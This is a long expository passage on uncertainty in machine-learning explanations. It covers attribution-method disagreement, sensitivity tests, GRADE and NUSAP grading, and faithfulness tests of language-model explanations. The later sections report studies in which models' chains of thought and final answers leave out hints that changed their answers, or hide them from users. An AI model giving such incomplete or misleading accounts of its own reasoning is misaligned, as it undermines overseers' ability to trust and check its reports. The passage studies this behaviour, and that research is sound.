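Dellsén replies in *Realism and the Absence of Rivals* that the chance of an unconceived rival varies between theories, depending on how the scientific community is organised and how long scientists have accepted the theory. Absence of evidence is evidence of absence when people have searched in a way that would probably have found something.

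How much the absence of a known rival supports a theory can depend heavily on the field that searched for one. Suppose the probability that a theory has a serious rival is initially 0.5, and that a big, competitive field would have a 0.3 probability of finding the rival each decade, if it exists. After fifty years in which nobody finds one, the probability that it exists falls to 0.14. In a small field that discourages dissent, the chance of discovery might be only 0.02 per decade, and fifty years without finding a rival would reduce the probability only to 0.47.

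Dellsén gives a convincing reason not to treat all theories alike, but these calculations depend on the chance of discovering a rival theory, which nobody knows. A defender of Stanford could also say that the most important rivals are the hardest to imagine, so the chance of discovering them stays low however many people are looking.

In ordinary repair work, people can measure the reserve. Suppose a company has records of 1,000 stoppages in which the technician wrote down her suspected causes before opening the machine. In 40 of them the cause was something she hadn't listed, so the reserve is 0.04. Ten of those 40 stoppages were sudden, so u is 0.25, and the posterior for the board is 0.65. If the company hadn't recorded which of the 40 were sudden, the posterior could range only from 0.60 to 0.67. The count misses causes that nobody recognised even after opening the machine.

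A historian could try to count overlooked rivals in science in the same way, but would face Hempel's problem of the reference class. The share of theories that turned out to have serious unconceived rivals may be high among all those scientists have ever accepted, but lower among those that large, competitive communities have tested for decades. Under Hempel's rule, the historian should use the narrower class, but it contains few theories, and nobody yet knows whether the ones scientists still accept have such rivals.

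## Uncertainty that has not been measured: how to find it and grade it

Nobody can find the correct score for debt by inspecting a complex model, but some of the unmeasured uncertainty in a computed explanation is easy to locate because it comes from choices an analyst made before calculating anything.

The bank's interval for debt, 0.16 to 0.44, depends on three such choices: the method (the Shapley score), the baseline (the average applicant) and the set of candidate models (those in which risk rises in a straight line with debt). A reader could not tell from the interval whether any of these choices was poor.

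### What the choices can change

Changing the baseline from average to approved applicants raised debt's contribution from 0.30 to 0.46. If refused applicants have debts averaging 50% of income, comparing her with them gives 0.02 × (45 − 50) = −0.10, so the same debt counts in her favour. All three figures are correct, but each compares her with a different group.

The baseline also affects how well an explanation scores in tests. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) applied Integrated Gradients to 500 photographs with three baselines and scored the results on whether the top-ranked pixels mattered to the model. The score was 0.156 with an all-zero image, 0.272 with an average image and 0.304 with a blurred copy of the photograph. Some of this difference may come from the test, because the test also has to replace the pixels it removes.

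The choice of method can matter even more. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) gives the example of a model whose output is 1 − e^(−5x), which rises steeply and then levels off. At x = 1 the slope is only 0.034, so a method that reports slopes makes the input look almost irrelevant. A method that adds up the whole rise from x = 0 gives the input a score of 0.993. Neither number contains sampling error. Sarpong and Commey conclude that a score is underdetermined unless the analyst also reports the choices behind it.

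### The disagreement problem

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) named the problem in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. They first interviewed 25 data scientists. Of these, 22 said they almost always used several explanation methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. The data scientists worried when two methods gave different top inputs, ranked them differently, or differed on whether an input raised or lowered the prediction. Few cared about differences in the raw scores.

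The researchers then compared six methods on four datasets, using enough samples that more would have changed little, so most of the disagreement came from the methods rather than the sampling noise that BayesLIME measures. For a neural network trained on the COMPAS data about defendants, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations on multiple cases, meaning that one method tended to rank inputs high when the other ranked them low. For a model that classifies news stories, most pairs agreed on which word held a given rank for fewer than a tenth of the top 11 ranks. On photographs, agreement depended on whether the methods scored patches or single pixels. LIME and KernelSHAP, which scored patches, had a rank correlation of 0.90, while two gradient methods that scored single pixels had a correlation of 0.001.

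In a separate online study, Krishna and colleagues showed 25 researchers and practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations. They often chose between the explanations based on the method's reputation or their own intuition. Fourteen of them had met such conflicts in their own work. Of these, seven used personal rules of thumb and five described no way of resolving the conflict. Those 12 people make up the paper's often-repeated figure of 86% of practitioners without a principled approach. The other two suggested measuring fidelity.

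Sarpong and Commey object that many of these methods calculate different quantities, so nobody should expect them to agree. They argue that a disagreement reveals something about the model only if the methods share a baseline and other choices. This seems right, but it doesn't help an applicant who receives one list of reasons and no explanation of the choices behind it.

*Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025) later found similar disagreement when it used LIME and a version of Integrated Gradients to rank the same explanations from language models. Across 10,880 examples, the two methods chose the same top explanation only about 20% of the time.

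*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) kept the explanation method the same and varied the model. The study trained four kinds of tree ensemble and a logistic regression (a linear model) on 24 datasets, then compared their SHAP feature rankings on cases where all five gave the same yes-or-no answer. Of 93,510 comparisons, 35.4% had a rank correlation below 0.5. The correlation averaged 0.68 between two tree models but 0.42 between a tree model and the linear one. For defendants whom both types of model rated high-risk, SHAP usually ranked prior convictions first for one tree model and age first for the linear model.

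These figures probably overstate how often equally good models disagree. Two models can both recommend refusal when one estimates the risk at 51% and the other at 95%, and the linear model was slightly less accurate (79%, against 82–83%). A follow-up experiment found perfect agreement between tree models trained with different random seeds, but the seed probably has no effect under that software's default settings. Still, the main finding has a plausible cause, which is that a linear model cannot represent an interaction between two inputs. Thackshanaramana argues that more data will therefore not close the gap where inputs interact. *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* (2026) makes the more general point that finite data cannot show which of several equally plausible explanations is true.

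### Local rules that contradict one another

Explanations from a single method can also conflict. Suppose a bank's software explains one refusal with the rule "refuse if debt is above 40%" and a similar applicant's approval with the rule "approve if income is above 50,000". Each rule fits the case it came from, but a third applicant with a debt of 45% and an income of 60,000 falls under both.

Bobek and Mozolewski (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Epistemic Uncertainty in Local Rule-Based Explanations*, developed a way to detect such conflicts and reduce them:

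1. An explainer produces one rule for each case in the data.
2. For each case, the software finds the most similar cases and checks which of them each rule covers. If one rule covers eight neighbours, another covers six and three fall under both, the rules share 3 of 11 cases, or 27%.
3. Two rules contradict each other if they predict different outcomes and share at least 1% of the cases. The contradiction counts for more if the overlap is large or the rules use the same inputs.
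4. The software looks at the shared cases, finds the input and threshold that best separate the conflicting outcomes, and adds that condition to the rule that is too general. The narrower rule must still cover the case it explains.

The first rule might become "refuse if debt is above 40% and income is below 55,000", and then only the approval rule would apply to the third applicant.

On six standard datasets, the average contradiction score fell by 10.6%, while the rules' predictive accuracy hardly changed (up 0.12%). The gains were much larger for a coal-cutting machine, for which experts had already written rules describing its operating states. The software kept the experts' rules fixed and narrowed only its own. Contradictions fell by 69%, and the accuracy score rose by 15%.

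The fall in contradictions is weak evidence that the rules improved, because narrowing a rule can never increase its overlap with others. The accuracy score is better evidence, but Bobek and Mozolewski calculated it against the true outcomes, not the model's outputs, so it doesn't measure whether the rules describe the model faithfully. The method is probably most useful for showing a bank which applicants fall under two incompatible explanations.

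### Changing one choice at a time

The most direct way to find unmeasured uncertainty is to change one choice, keep everything else the same and check whether the conclusion still holds. Analysts call this a sensitivity test. It shows which choices affect the conclusion, often a minority of them.

Testing choices one at a time can miss their combined effect. Suppose the bank considers a second model in which risk stops rising once debt reaches 35% of income, and a second baseline of 40%.

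| | Baseline of 30% | Baseline of 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Risk keeps rising with debt | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Risk levels off at 35% | 0.10 | 0 |

Either change alone leaves debt with a contribution of 0.10. Both together leave it with none.

Thackshanaramana proposes summarising such a test by the average rank correlation between the explanations from several models that make the same prediction. A fifth model agreed with the first four 89% of the time when their average was above 0.7, and 34% of the time when it was below 0.5. The average measures the spread only among the models someone trained, so a sixth model of a new type could disagree with all five. The paper calls the measure a heuristic without statistical guarantees.

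### Comparing independent methods

If several methods give the same explanation, it is less likely to be a quirk of one of them. *XALIGN* (2026) concludes this from loan data, where three methods showed similar patterns for loan size and duration, but adds that agreement does not prove the learned relationship correct.

Agreement between two methods is weaker evidence when they tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose each method names the wrong main input in 20 cases out of 100, and there are ten inputs. If their errors are independent and spread evenly over the other inputs, both methods are right in 64 cases and choose the same wrong input in fewer than one, so when they agree they are right 99% of the time. Now suppose they share a weakness, such as testing the model on unrealistic applicants, and make the same mistake in 15 cases. If they are both right in 75 cases and agree in 90, they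 are right 83% of the time when they agree, compared with 80% for one method alone.

Attribution methods may agree because they share weaknesses. *Feature salience* (2026) tested five of them on images with and without watermarks and at different brightness levels, and concluded that explanations depend on how conspicuous a feature is rather than how useful it is for the task. Developers can also train a model so that the methods agree. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues, 2023) made agreement one of the training goals. Agreement between those methods is then no longer independent evidence that they are right.

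Agreement between explanation methods may still help identify unreliable predictions. In a pilot study of malaria detection, *Explainable Deep Learning for Malaria Parasite Detection and Species Differentiation* (2026) compared three methods that highlight parts of a blood-smear image. The model was right 89.5% of the time when all three supported its prediction and 73.8% when none did. This is evidence about the diagnoses, not about whether the model used the highlighted areas. Adding agreement to the model's own confidence improved error detection only slightly.

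### Testing on cases with a known answer

An analyst can also build a model whose correct explanation is already known. The bank could program a model that uses only debt and check whether its explanation software ranks debt first. If it doesn't, the error is in the software.

A model may learn to use a different input from the one that produced the outcomes in its training data, so knowing which input produced them does not establish which one the model uses. *XAI-Units* (2025) therefore argues that known answers can be trusted only when the model is handcrafted. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) criticises several earlier tests for defining the right answer independently of the model.

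Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, used a physical system instead. They trained a network to forecast the Lorenz system, three equations that serve as a standard example of chaos, and its forecasts were almost perfect. They worked out the true effect of each input from the equations in three ways, giving one reference for each of three families of explanation methods. With one exception, the methods' estimates of the size of the effects correlated strongly with their own family's reference (0.86 to 0.99). Their correlations with another family's reference were much weaker (0.19 to 0.33). An analyst who had used only one reference would have wrongly concluded that most of the methods were bad.

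The explanations also tended to differ most from the physics where the forecasts were best. Small errors barely grow in the calm parts of the system, so a network can forecast well there without having learned the right relationships. Higgs and colleagues attribute the mismatch to what the network learned. But they compared the explanations with references derived from the physics, not from the network, so some of the mismatch could come from the explanation methods.

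In another test, the analyst replaces the model's trained weights with random numbers. If the explanation stays much the same, it cannot have depended on what the model learned. Sarpong and Commey report that guided backpropagation, a popular image method, fails this test, and that passing it is necessary but not sufficient. All tests with known answers have a similar limit, because a method that works on a simple model may fail on the bank's real one.

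### Listing the assumptions

Analysts can still record choices that are impractical to vary. Sarpong and Commey offer a ten-item checklist that includes the model, the baseline, the number of samples and the known weaknesses of the method. In their example of a credit model, the scores have no sampling error, but income and the debt ratio are correlated at 0.71, so the scores may understate their joint effect. The checklist discloses this possible error but does not measure it.

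In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) ask the people responsible for decisions about deploying AI systems to list the simplifications they know to be false and argue that each is true enough for the decision. These decision-makers also keep a register of what they don't understand and whether it matters. The researchers tried this on two scenarios but have not yet tested any decision-maker's understanding.

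A list leaves out the alternatives that nobody has thought of. But it gives other people something to check, and an outsider may notice an assumption that the bank's staff no longer see.

### Grading medical evidence with GRADE

Once the doubts are written down, someone has to judge how serious they are. The most widely used system for doing this without a probability is GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation), which an international working group developed for medicine from 2000 onwards. Like the confidence scale of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, it uses ordered words, rating certainty as high, moderate, low or very low.

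The assessor grades all the evidence about one outcome together. Randomised trials start at high, and observational studies usually start at low. The assessor then looks for five problems:

- **Risk of bias:** were the studies badly designed or carried out?
- **Inconsistency:** do their results differ without a good reason?
- **Indirectness:** did they study different patients, treatments or outcomes from the ones in question?
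- **Imprecision:** is the interval too wide to support a decision?
- **Publication bias:** are there probably unpublished studies with other results?

A serious problem lowers the grade by one level and a very serious one by two. The assessor can raise the grade, mainly for observational studies, if the effect is very large, if it grows with the dose, or if the remaining biases would have made it look smaller than it is.

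Suppose trials show that a drug shortens hospital stays by 1.5 days, with a 95% interval of 1.1 to 1.9. A doctor is considering the drug for a patient who is 85, but most of the trial patients were under 50, and the trials' results differ for no clear reason. These two doubts lower the grade of the evidence from high to low. The interval doesn't account for them and stays just as narrow, so the doctor learns of them from the grade.

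Assessors agree reasonably well if they follow the steps. Reem Mustafa and colleagues (2013) asked 25 people to grade the evidence for 16 outcomes. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the reliability between two raters was about 0.3 when they relied on their overall impression and about 0.7 when they used GRADE.

But assessors can agree on a grade that is a poor guide to how far off the result is. Gerald Gartlehner and colleagues (2015) tested an American version of GRADE on 160 sets of evidence and found that its grades were only slightly better than chance at predicting which estimates would hold up as more evidence arrived. Estimates graded high held up less often than people expected, and estimates graded low held up more often.

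### Scoring data and models with NUSAP

Silvio Funtowicz and Jerome Ravetz designed NUSAP (1990) for the numbers that scientists give to policymakers. The name stands for numeral, unit, spread, assessment and pedigree. The first three are the familiar parts of a measurement, such as 0.30 points of risk, plus or minus 0.14. Assessment is an overall judgement of reliability. Pedigree describes how someone arrived at the number, and experts usually score it from 0 to 4 on several criteria. For the bank's weight for debt, the scores might be:

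| Criterion | What earns a 4 | What earns a 0 | Weight for debt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy | An exact measure of the thing in question | No clear relation to it | 3 |
| Empirical basis | A large sample of direct measurements | Crude speculation | 4 |
| Method | The best available practice | No discernible rigour | 3 |
| Validation | Comparison with independent measurements | No validation | 0 |

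Analysts often average the scores and divide by the maximum, which here gives 10/16, or 0.63. But a reader can't tell from that number that nobody has checked the weight against independent data, which is the most useful entry.

Jeroen van der Sluijs and colleagues combined pedigree scores with sensitivity tests in environmental models. The inputs to examine first are those with a weak pedigree and a large effect on the result. Inputs with a weak pedigree but little effect can be examined later. This would be a sensible way for the bank to decide which of its assumptions to investigate.

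Experts usually score the pedigree individually and then discuss their differences, and some reports show the full range of scores. There are fewer figures on how well experts agree when scoring pedigree than when using GRADE.

A pedigree score describes the quality of the support, not the size of the error, so it isn't a measurement of uncertainty even though it comes from a stated procedure. A weight with a score of 2 is not twice as reliable as one with a score of 1, and neither score gives a range for the true weight. Some environmental databases convert pedigree scores into error margins. These margins originally came from expert judgement, and checking them means comparing them with known errors.

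### When an assumption can become a bound

Sometimes an analyst can replace an assumption with a range and work out the most extreme results that range allows. These results bound the effect of the assumption, so that part of the uncertainty is now measured.

Missing data are the simplest case. The bank estimated a 70% default rate from 140 defaults among 200 borrowers. Suppose it finds 20 more borrowers like them but doesn't know whether they defaulted, because it sold their loans. If none of them defaulted, the rate among all 220 is 64%, and if all of them did, it is 73%. The true rate must lie between the two, no matter why the data are missing.

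The baseline can work the same way. If the bank can justify any baseline from 22% to 30%, debt contributes between 0.30 and 0.46. Each of these figures also has its own error, about 0.20 either way at a baseline of 22%, so the combined range runs from 0.16 to 0.66. Checking the two ends is enough here because the contribution moves in only one direction as the baseline changes. With a more complicated model, the extreme might lie somewhere in the middle, and trying a few alternatives could miss it. The analyst would then have to search the whole range, as Marx and colleagues do for models that fit almost equally well.

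An analyst can even limit the effect of a cause that nobody recorded. Suppose borrowers who miss a phone bill default twice as often as others, and the bank wonders whether job loss explains both. Peng Ding and Tyler VanderWeele (2016) proved that a hidden factor can inflate such a ratio by at most

B = a × b / (a + b − 1)

Here a is how many times more common job loss is among people who missed a bill, and b is how many times job loss multiplies the risk of default. If both are 3, B is 1.8, so a ratio of at least 2 / 1.8 = 1.11 remains after accounting for job loss. If both are 4, B is 2.29, and job loss could explain the whole difference.

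As long as a and b are guesses, this is only a sensitivity test. But B can never exceed a, however strongly job loss affects default. If a survey shows that job loss is at most 1.6 times as common among people who missed a bill as among people who didn't, a ratio of at least 1.25 remains after accounting for job loss. That measurement is enough to rule out job loss as the whole explanation, although the bank would need separate limits for divorce, illness and any other cause it hasn't recorded.

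## Explanations written by language models

Suppose the bank gives the applicant's file to a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to predict how a text continues. The model writes, "I recommend refusal. Her debt is 45% of her income, and freelance earnings are hard to predict." This explanation requires no baseline or attribution method, and the applicant can understand it. But it contains no score, so we can't calculate an interval for one.

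A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible next token, picks one and adds it to the text. It writes explanations the same way, without using any record of how it reached its answer. Researchers call an explanation that comes after the answer a self-explanation. When the model works through the problem in writing before answering, they call that text a chain of thought. A chain of thought can affect the answer, because the model's earlier words are part of the input for its later ones.

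The token probabilities don't measure how likely the explanation is to be wrong. After "her debt is 45% of her", the word "income" may have a probability of 0.99, and that probability would be just as high if debt had played no part in the recommendation. Most software shows only the chosen words, not their probabilities. Braun, Loose and colleagues (2026) note in *U-Space* that wrong conclusions can come with fluent explanations and an authoritative tone, so a reader can't detect errors from the quality of the writing.

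### Correct reasoning and faithful reasoning

A language model can give a correct line of reasoning that isn't how it reached its answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) recounts an example in which researchers examined the internal workings of the model Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. Part of the calculation used something like a memorised table, with entries for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60. When asked how it got the answer, the model described adding the digits column by column and carrying the one. That is a correct way to add, but the description left out the table.

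In another of their examples, a model calculating the perimeter of a right triangle with sides of 5 and 12 gives the third side as 16 instead of 13. A few lines later it uses 13 without mentioning the change and gets the correct perimeter, 30. Following the written steps would have given 33, so something other than those steps produced the answer.

For Barez and colleagues, a faithful explanation has to identify all the factors that mattered causally and describe correctly how they led to the answer, but it doesn't have to describe every internal calculation. An explanation can therefore be faithful even if the model is wrong, for example when the model mistakenly believes that the bank's limit is 30%, applies that limit and reports doing so.

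Some readers mainly need an explanation to justify the answer, while others need it to show how the model reached the answer. A doctor who gets a correct diagnosis with a sound textbook justification can check it against the patient, even if the model copied the diagnosis from similar cases in its training data. Someone deciding whether to trust the model with the next patient needs to know about the copying. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, warns that an explanation can be readable and persuasive while misrepresenting the model's decision process.

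### Planting a reason and looking for it

Checking faithfulness directly would require knowing the model's real reasons. *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (2023) points out that researchers usually don't know them, so they change the input and watch what happens to the answer. The most common test plants a reason:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
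2. Ask again with a hint that points to a different option, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B".
3. Keep only the cases in which the answer switches to the hinted option.
4. Check whether the explanation mentions the hint's influence.

Only the hint has changed, so unless the switch was due to chance, the hint must have contributed to it. An explanation that leaves out the hint is therefore incomplete, whatever else went on inside the model.

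Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues (2023), in *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations*, ran an early version of this test on small models trained to explain their answers. One model compared a description of a man in a black suit with the sentence "A tall person in a suit". It judged that the description neither confirmed nor ruled out the sentence, because not all men are tall. When the researchers changed "a suit" to "a blue suit", the model switched to "contradiction", which is reasonable, but gave the reason that "a man is not a tall person". The word "blue" had changed the answer but was missing from the explanation. The researchers found inserted words that had this effect for up to 37% of test cases on one dataset and up to 59% on another. These are not overall rates of unfaithfulness, because the software searched for words that would cause the problem.

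Also in 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues biased larger models, GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0, by arranging the sample questions in a prompt so that the right answer was always in the same position. According to Barez and colleagues, accuracy fell by as much as 36%, and the explanations justified the wrong answers in detail and never mentioned the pattern. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) found that the result depended heavily on the model and the dataset, and concluded that users can't generally trust such explanations.

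### Reasoning models

By 2025, developers were training *reasoning models*, which write long chains of thought and learn from whether their final answers are right. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025) compared three of them with non-reasoning models. A language model judged whether each chain of thought described the hint's effect on the answer, rather than only repeating the hint. The table gives the percentage of switched answers whose chains of thought passed this test.

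| Hint | Qwen | Gemini | DeepSeek-R1 | Best older model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A professor's opinion | 47 | 68 | 59 | 13 |
| A long argument for one option | 16 | 47 | 34 | 2 |
| A black square beside one option, as in the solved examples | 17 | 35 | 25 | 3 |
| An answer inserted as if the model had given it earlier | 10 | 0 | 6 | 0 |

When the user replied only "I don't think that is right. Are you sure?", almost no model gave that reply as its reason for changing its answer.

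Chua and Evans suspect that training is part of the reason the older models left out the hint. Developers had rewarded those models for responses that people would like, judging the working as well as the answer. In an experiment, GPT-4o scored pairs of responses, one that mentioned the hint and one that didn't, and strongly preferred those that didn't. This evidence is indirect because GPT-4o was standing in for the developers' unreleased reward systems.

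Even a perfectly faithful model would not score 100% on this test. Chua and Evans found that answers changed 1–5% of the time for reasons unrelated to a hint, compared with about 10–30% when a hint was present. Suppose a model switches its answer on 10 of 100 questions after a hint, but would have switched to the same option on 2 of those 10 anyway. If it reported every real influence and invented none, it would score 80%.

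In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested models with six kinds of hint. When a hint changed its answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, applied the same six kinds to 12 open-weight reasoning models, with 498 questions and 41,832 runs. The five kinds of hint that added text to the question changed the answer to the hinted one in 10,276 cases. The acknowledgement rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale and had little to do with model size. Models most often mentioned hints that involved breaking a rule, such as an answer key obtained without permission (79.4%), and least often mentioned being told that they had chosen the same option in an earlier conversation (35.5%).

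The average across all cases was 69.7%, and because there were so many cases, the sampling error is less than one percentage point either way. That figure came from one judge, Claude Sonnet 4. A second procedure, which searched for keywords and referred unclear cases to three other models, gave 82.6% for the same texts. Qwen3.5-27B ranked seventh of the twelve under the first judge and first under the second. The choice of judge therefore affects the result far more than sampling error does, and an interval calculated from either judge's results alone would not include that uncertainty.

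The acknowledgement rate also depends on how the hints are worded. Young measured a rate of 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1, almost twice the rate in Chen's study, and attributes the difference partly to more explicit hints. So an acknowledgement rate for DeepSeek-R1 is meaningful only with a description of the test.

Young also compared the chain of thought with the final answer, which is often the only part a user reads. In a rough keyword count, about 87.5% of the chains of thought mentioned the hint, but only 28.6% of the final answers did. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Mentioning the hint falls short of admitting that it influenced the answer, but a user who read only that model's final answers would not learn that there was a hint.

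### Removing steps from the reasoning

Hint tests examine one factor that the researchers chose. Barez and colleagues point out that a low score is evidence of unfaithfulness, but a high score doesn't show that the other steps mattered or that the model mentioned every influence. They also cite other researchers' warning that these tests can overstate unfaithfulness.

Other tests change the chain of thought itself. In "early answering", researchers cut the text off after each step in turn and ask for an answer. If a model writes six steps but already gives its final answer when cut off after two, the last four probably didn't produce that answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites work showing that models often keep writing long after they have settled on an answer. Researchers can also delete a single step. In one example, a model still gave 12 as the square root of 144 after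 they removed the line "144 = 12 × 12".

An edited chain of thought may be unrealistic, like the altered cases that attribution methods use, so the model's answer could change because the text is strange. An unchanged answer is also ambiguous, because a model can have several ways to reach the same result, and blocking one may cause it to use another.

Defenders of chains of thought reply that hard problems are different, since the model may be unable to solve them without the written steps. Barez and colleagues accept that faithfulness should be judged task by task. But they mention experiments in which models improved when they could write meaningless filler, such as rows of dots, before answering. So some of the benefit of writing may come from the extra computation, regardless of what the words mean.

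Many researchers nevertheless treat a model's chain of thought as a record of its reasoning. Barez and colleagues had GPT-4o classify 1,000 papers on chains of thought from 2024 and 2025. In 217 of them, a method or safety argument depended on the chain of thought being faithful. The proportion was higher among the papers on medical AI, at 14 out of 35.

### Do explanations help predict the model?

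Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, reached a more favourable result with a different test. If an explanation reports the model's real criteria, it should help someone predict what the model will do in a similar case. They gave 18 models questions such as whether a patient has heart disease, then chose a second patient who differed in at most two respects. Five other models predicted the answer for the second patient, with and without the explanation of the first answer. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

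gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 75% to 82%, the gain is 0.07 / 0.25, or 28%. Over 7,000 pairs of cases, the gain ranged from 11% to 37%. Every model's explanations helped, but most wrong predictions remained wrong.

Between 5% and 15% of the explanations were so misleading that all five predictors got the second case wrong. In one example, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car run into four men and steering it into four women. It let the car continue, explaining that it would not actively intervene when the numbers were equal. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, the model steered the car into the men.

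Mayne and colleagues also found that a model's own explanations were more useful for prediction than explanations by other models, even stronger ones. They infer that models have some knowledge of themselves that outsiders lack. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) found no sign of this. They trained two small models to predict how changes to a prompt would affect their own behaviour and each other's. Each model predicted the other's behaviour just as well as the other predicted its own. The two studies used different models and tasks, so both results could be right, but the second makes it hard to assume that a model has special access to its own reasons.

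Developers are cautious in their system cards, which describe the abilities and risks of new models. Mayne and colleagues quote Anthropic's 2025 card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which said the company had no viable dedicated evaluations for faithful reasoning. Karvonen and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic, describe the company's June 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5. For that card, Anthropic used tools that read a model's internal activity to look for things the model had not put into words, such as a suspicion that it was being tested, and it hedged most of the findings. Anthropic evidently doesn't regard the written reasoning as a complete record.

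Those tools may not fill the gap either. Karvonen and colleagues tested whether three of them helped another model predict which changes to a prompt would affect ordinary behaviour. None improved its predictions over reading the conversation alone. The tools usually identified both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never the causal link between them.

### Asking the model how sure it is

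A simple way to put a number on the uncertainty of a written explanation is to ask the model to state its confidence. In *Quantifying Uncertainty in Natural Language Explanations of Large Language Models*, Tanneru, Agarwal and Lakkaraju (2023) asked three OpenAI models for a confidence between 0 and 100%, either in each step of their reasoning or in their ranking of the important words in the question. The questions came from five collections of maths and common-sense problems. The models' stated confidence averaged 94.46%, and was 100% for most explanations.

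Like a loan officer's stated confidence, such a number counts as measured uncertainty. But it is useless for deciding which explanations to trust if nearly all of them get the same number. The models in that experiment are now old, and newer ones may give more varied numbers. The bank would still have to check whether those numbers are well calibrated, and it has no list of right answers about faithfulness to check them against.

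### Scoring agreement between explanations

Tanneru and colleagues proposed measuring agreement instead. Their software either rewords the question ten times or asks the same question five times at a setting that makes the model's choice of words more random. It then compares each new explanation with the original. For two chains of thought, a and b, the score is

agreement = (steps of a with a match in b + steps of b with a match in a) / (steps in a + steps in b)

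A separate model decides whether two steps match, meaning that each implies the other. The final score is the average over all the new explanations.

Suppose the bank's model gives three steps: debt is 45% of income, the limit is 40%, so refuse. The bank then rewords the request three times.

| New explanation | Matching steps | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Debt is 45%; the limit is 40%; so refuse | 3 of 3 and 3 of 3 | 6/6 = 1.00 |
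| Debt is 45%; she missed a payment; so refuse | 2 of 3 and 2 of 3 | 4/6 = 0.67 |
| She missed a payment; so refuse | 1 of 3 and 1 of 2 | 2/5 = 0.40 |

The average is 0.69. The third explanation shares no reason with the original but still scores 0.40, because the conclusion counts as a step.

Tanneru and colleagues report that explanations with higher agreement tend to be more faithful and that correct answers come with more consistent explanations, but the evidence is suggestive at best. For chains of thought, the first finding is based on five averages, one for each collection of problems, and one of the five didn't fit the trend. For the second finding, the difference was statistically significant in only four of the 20 comparisons in their appendix, all of them for the oldest model on maths problems.

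Da, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Uncertainty of LLM Explanations*, argue that a list of steps hides the structure of the reasoning. They ask the model to break a question into sub-questions, answer each one, and link the answers into a diagram that shows which depends on which. They repeat this ten times and measure the distance between every pair of diagrams. The distance is the lowest total cost of turning one diagram into the other, where replacing a step with one of similar meaning costs little and deleting an unusual step costs a lot. The uncertainty score is the variance of these distances:

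U = Var(d₁₂, d₁₃, d₂₃, …)

Variance is an odd choice here because it measures how unequal the distances are, not how large. If three explanations all differ from one another by 6, the variance is 0, the same as for three identical explanations. If two are identical and the third differs from both by 6, the variance is 8. Partial disagreement can therefore get a higher uncertainty score than complete disagreement.

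To test the score, Da and colleagues compared it with faithfulness as measured by early answering. A good uncertainty score should fall as faithfulness rises, so its correlation with faithfulness should be close to −1. These are the results for maths problems:

| Model | Agreement of steps | Structure of steps |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | −0.12 | −0.35 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (smaller version) | −0.40 | −0.22 |
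| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.13 | −0.43 |
| Llama 3 8B | −0.04 | −0.14 |
| Phi-4 | −0.14 | +0.12 |

The new score did better for three of the five models, but even its best correlation accounts for less than a fifth of the variation in faithfulness. The researchers calculated the correlations over groups of 20 questions, so they don't show that either score can pick out a single unfaithful explanation.

### Why consistency is not accuracy

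Karvonen and colleagues found a mistake that a model made consistently. A program contained a function that took two numbers, named "max" and "min", and returned a random whole number. With the inputs 10 and 2, it returned numbers from 2 to 11, because it added the second input to a random number from 0 to 9. The model Gemma-3-27B wrongly described the range as 2 to 9 in 26 of 30 attempts. When the researchers renamed the inputs "a" and "b", the mistake appeared once in 30 attempts, so the names had caused the error. Because the model usually gave the same wrong description, resampling would have made that description look reliable.

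Unfaithful explanations can be as stable as faithful ones. Suppose the bank's model reacts to the applicant's postcode but attributes every refusal to her debt, because refusal letters in its training data usually mention debt. Ten rewordings produce ten matching explanations and an agreement score of 1, but none of the explanations mentions the postcode.

Low agreement between a model's explanations can also be misleading. The earlier applicant with all three warning signs had three sufficient reasons for refusal, so a model could be inconsistent by giving a different one each time, even though each was sufficient. Rewording the question may also change what the model relies on, in which case a faithful explanation should change too.

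Repeated runs can expose errors when the explanations disagree. Suppose the model reaches its recommendation in the same way on all ten runs, but six explanations name debt as the main reason and four name income. At least four must be wrong. If all ten name debt, they could all be right or all be wrong. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) recommends running the model more than once for any test of faithfulness, which helps to find such disagreements, but getting the same explanation each time is a poor reason to trust it.

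### Which part has been measured

Rewording the request and resampling the answer measure how much an explanation varies with phrasing and random word choice, much as repeated runs of LIME measure the variation in its scores. LIME's score approaches a defined value as the number of altered copies of the input grows. More samples of a written explanation only show more precisely what the model tends to write, and don't measure how far that is from the model's actual reasons.

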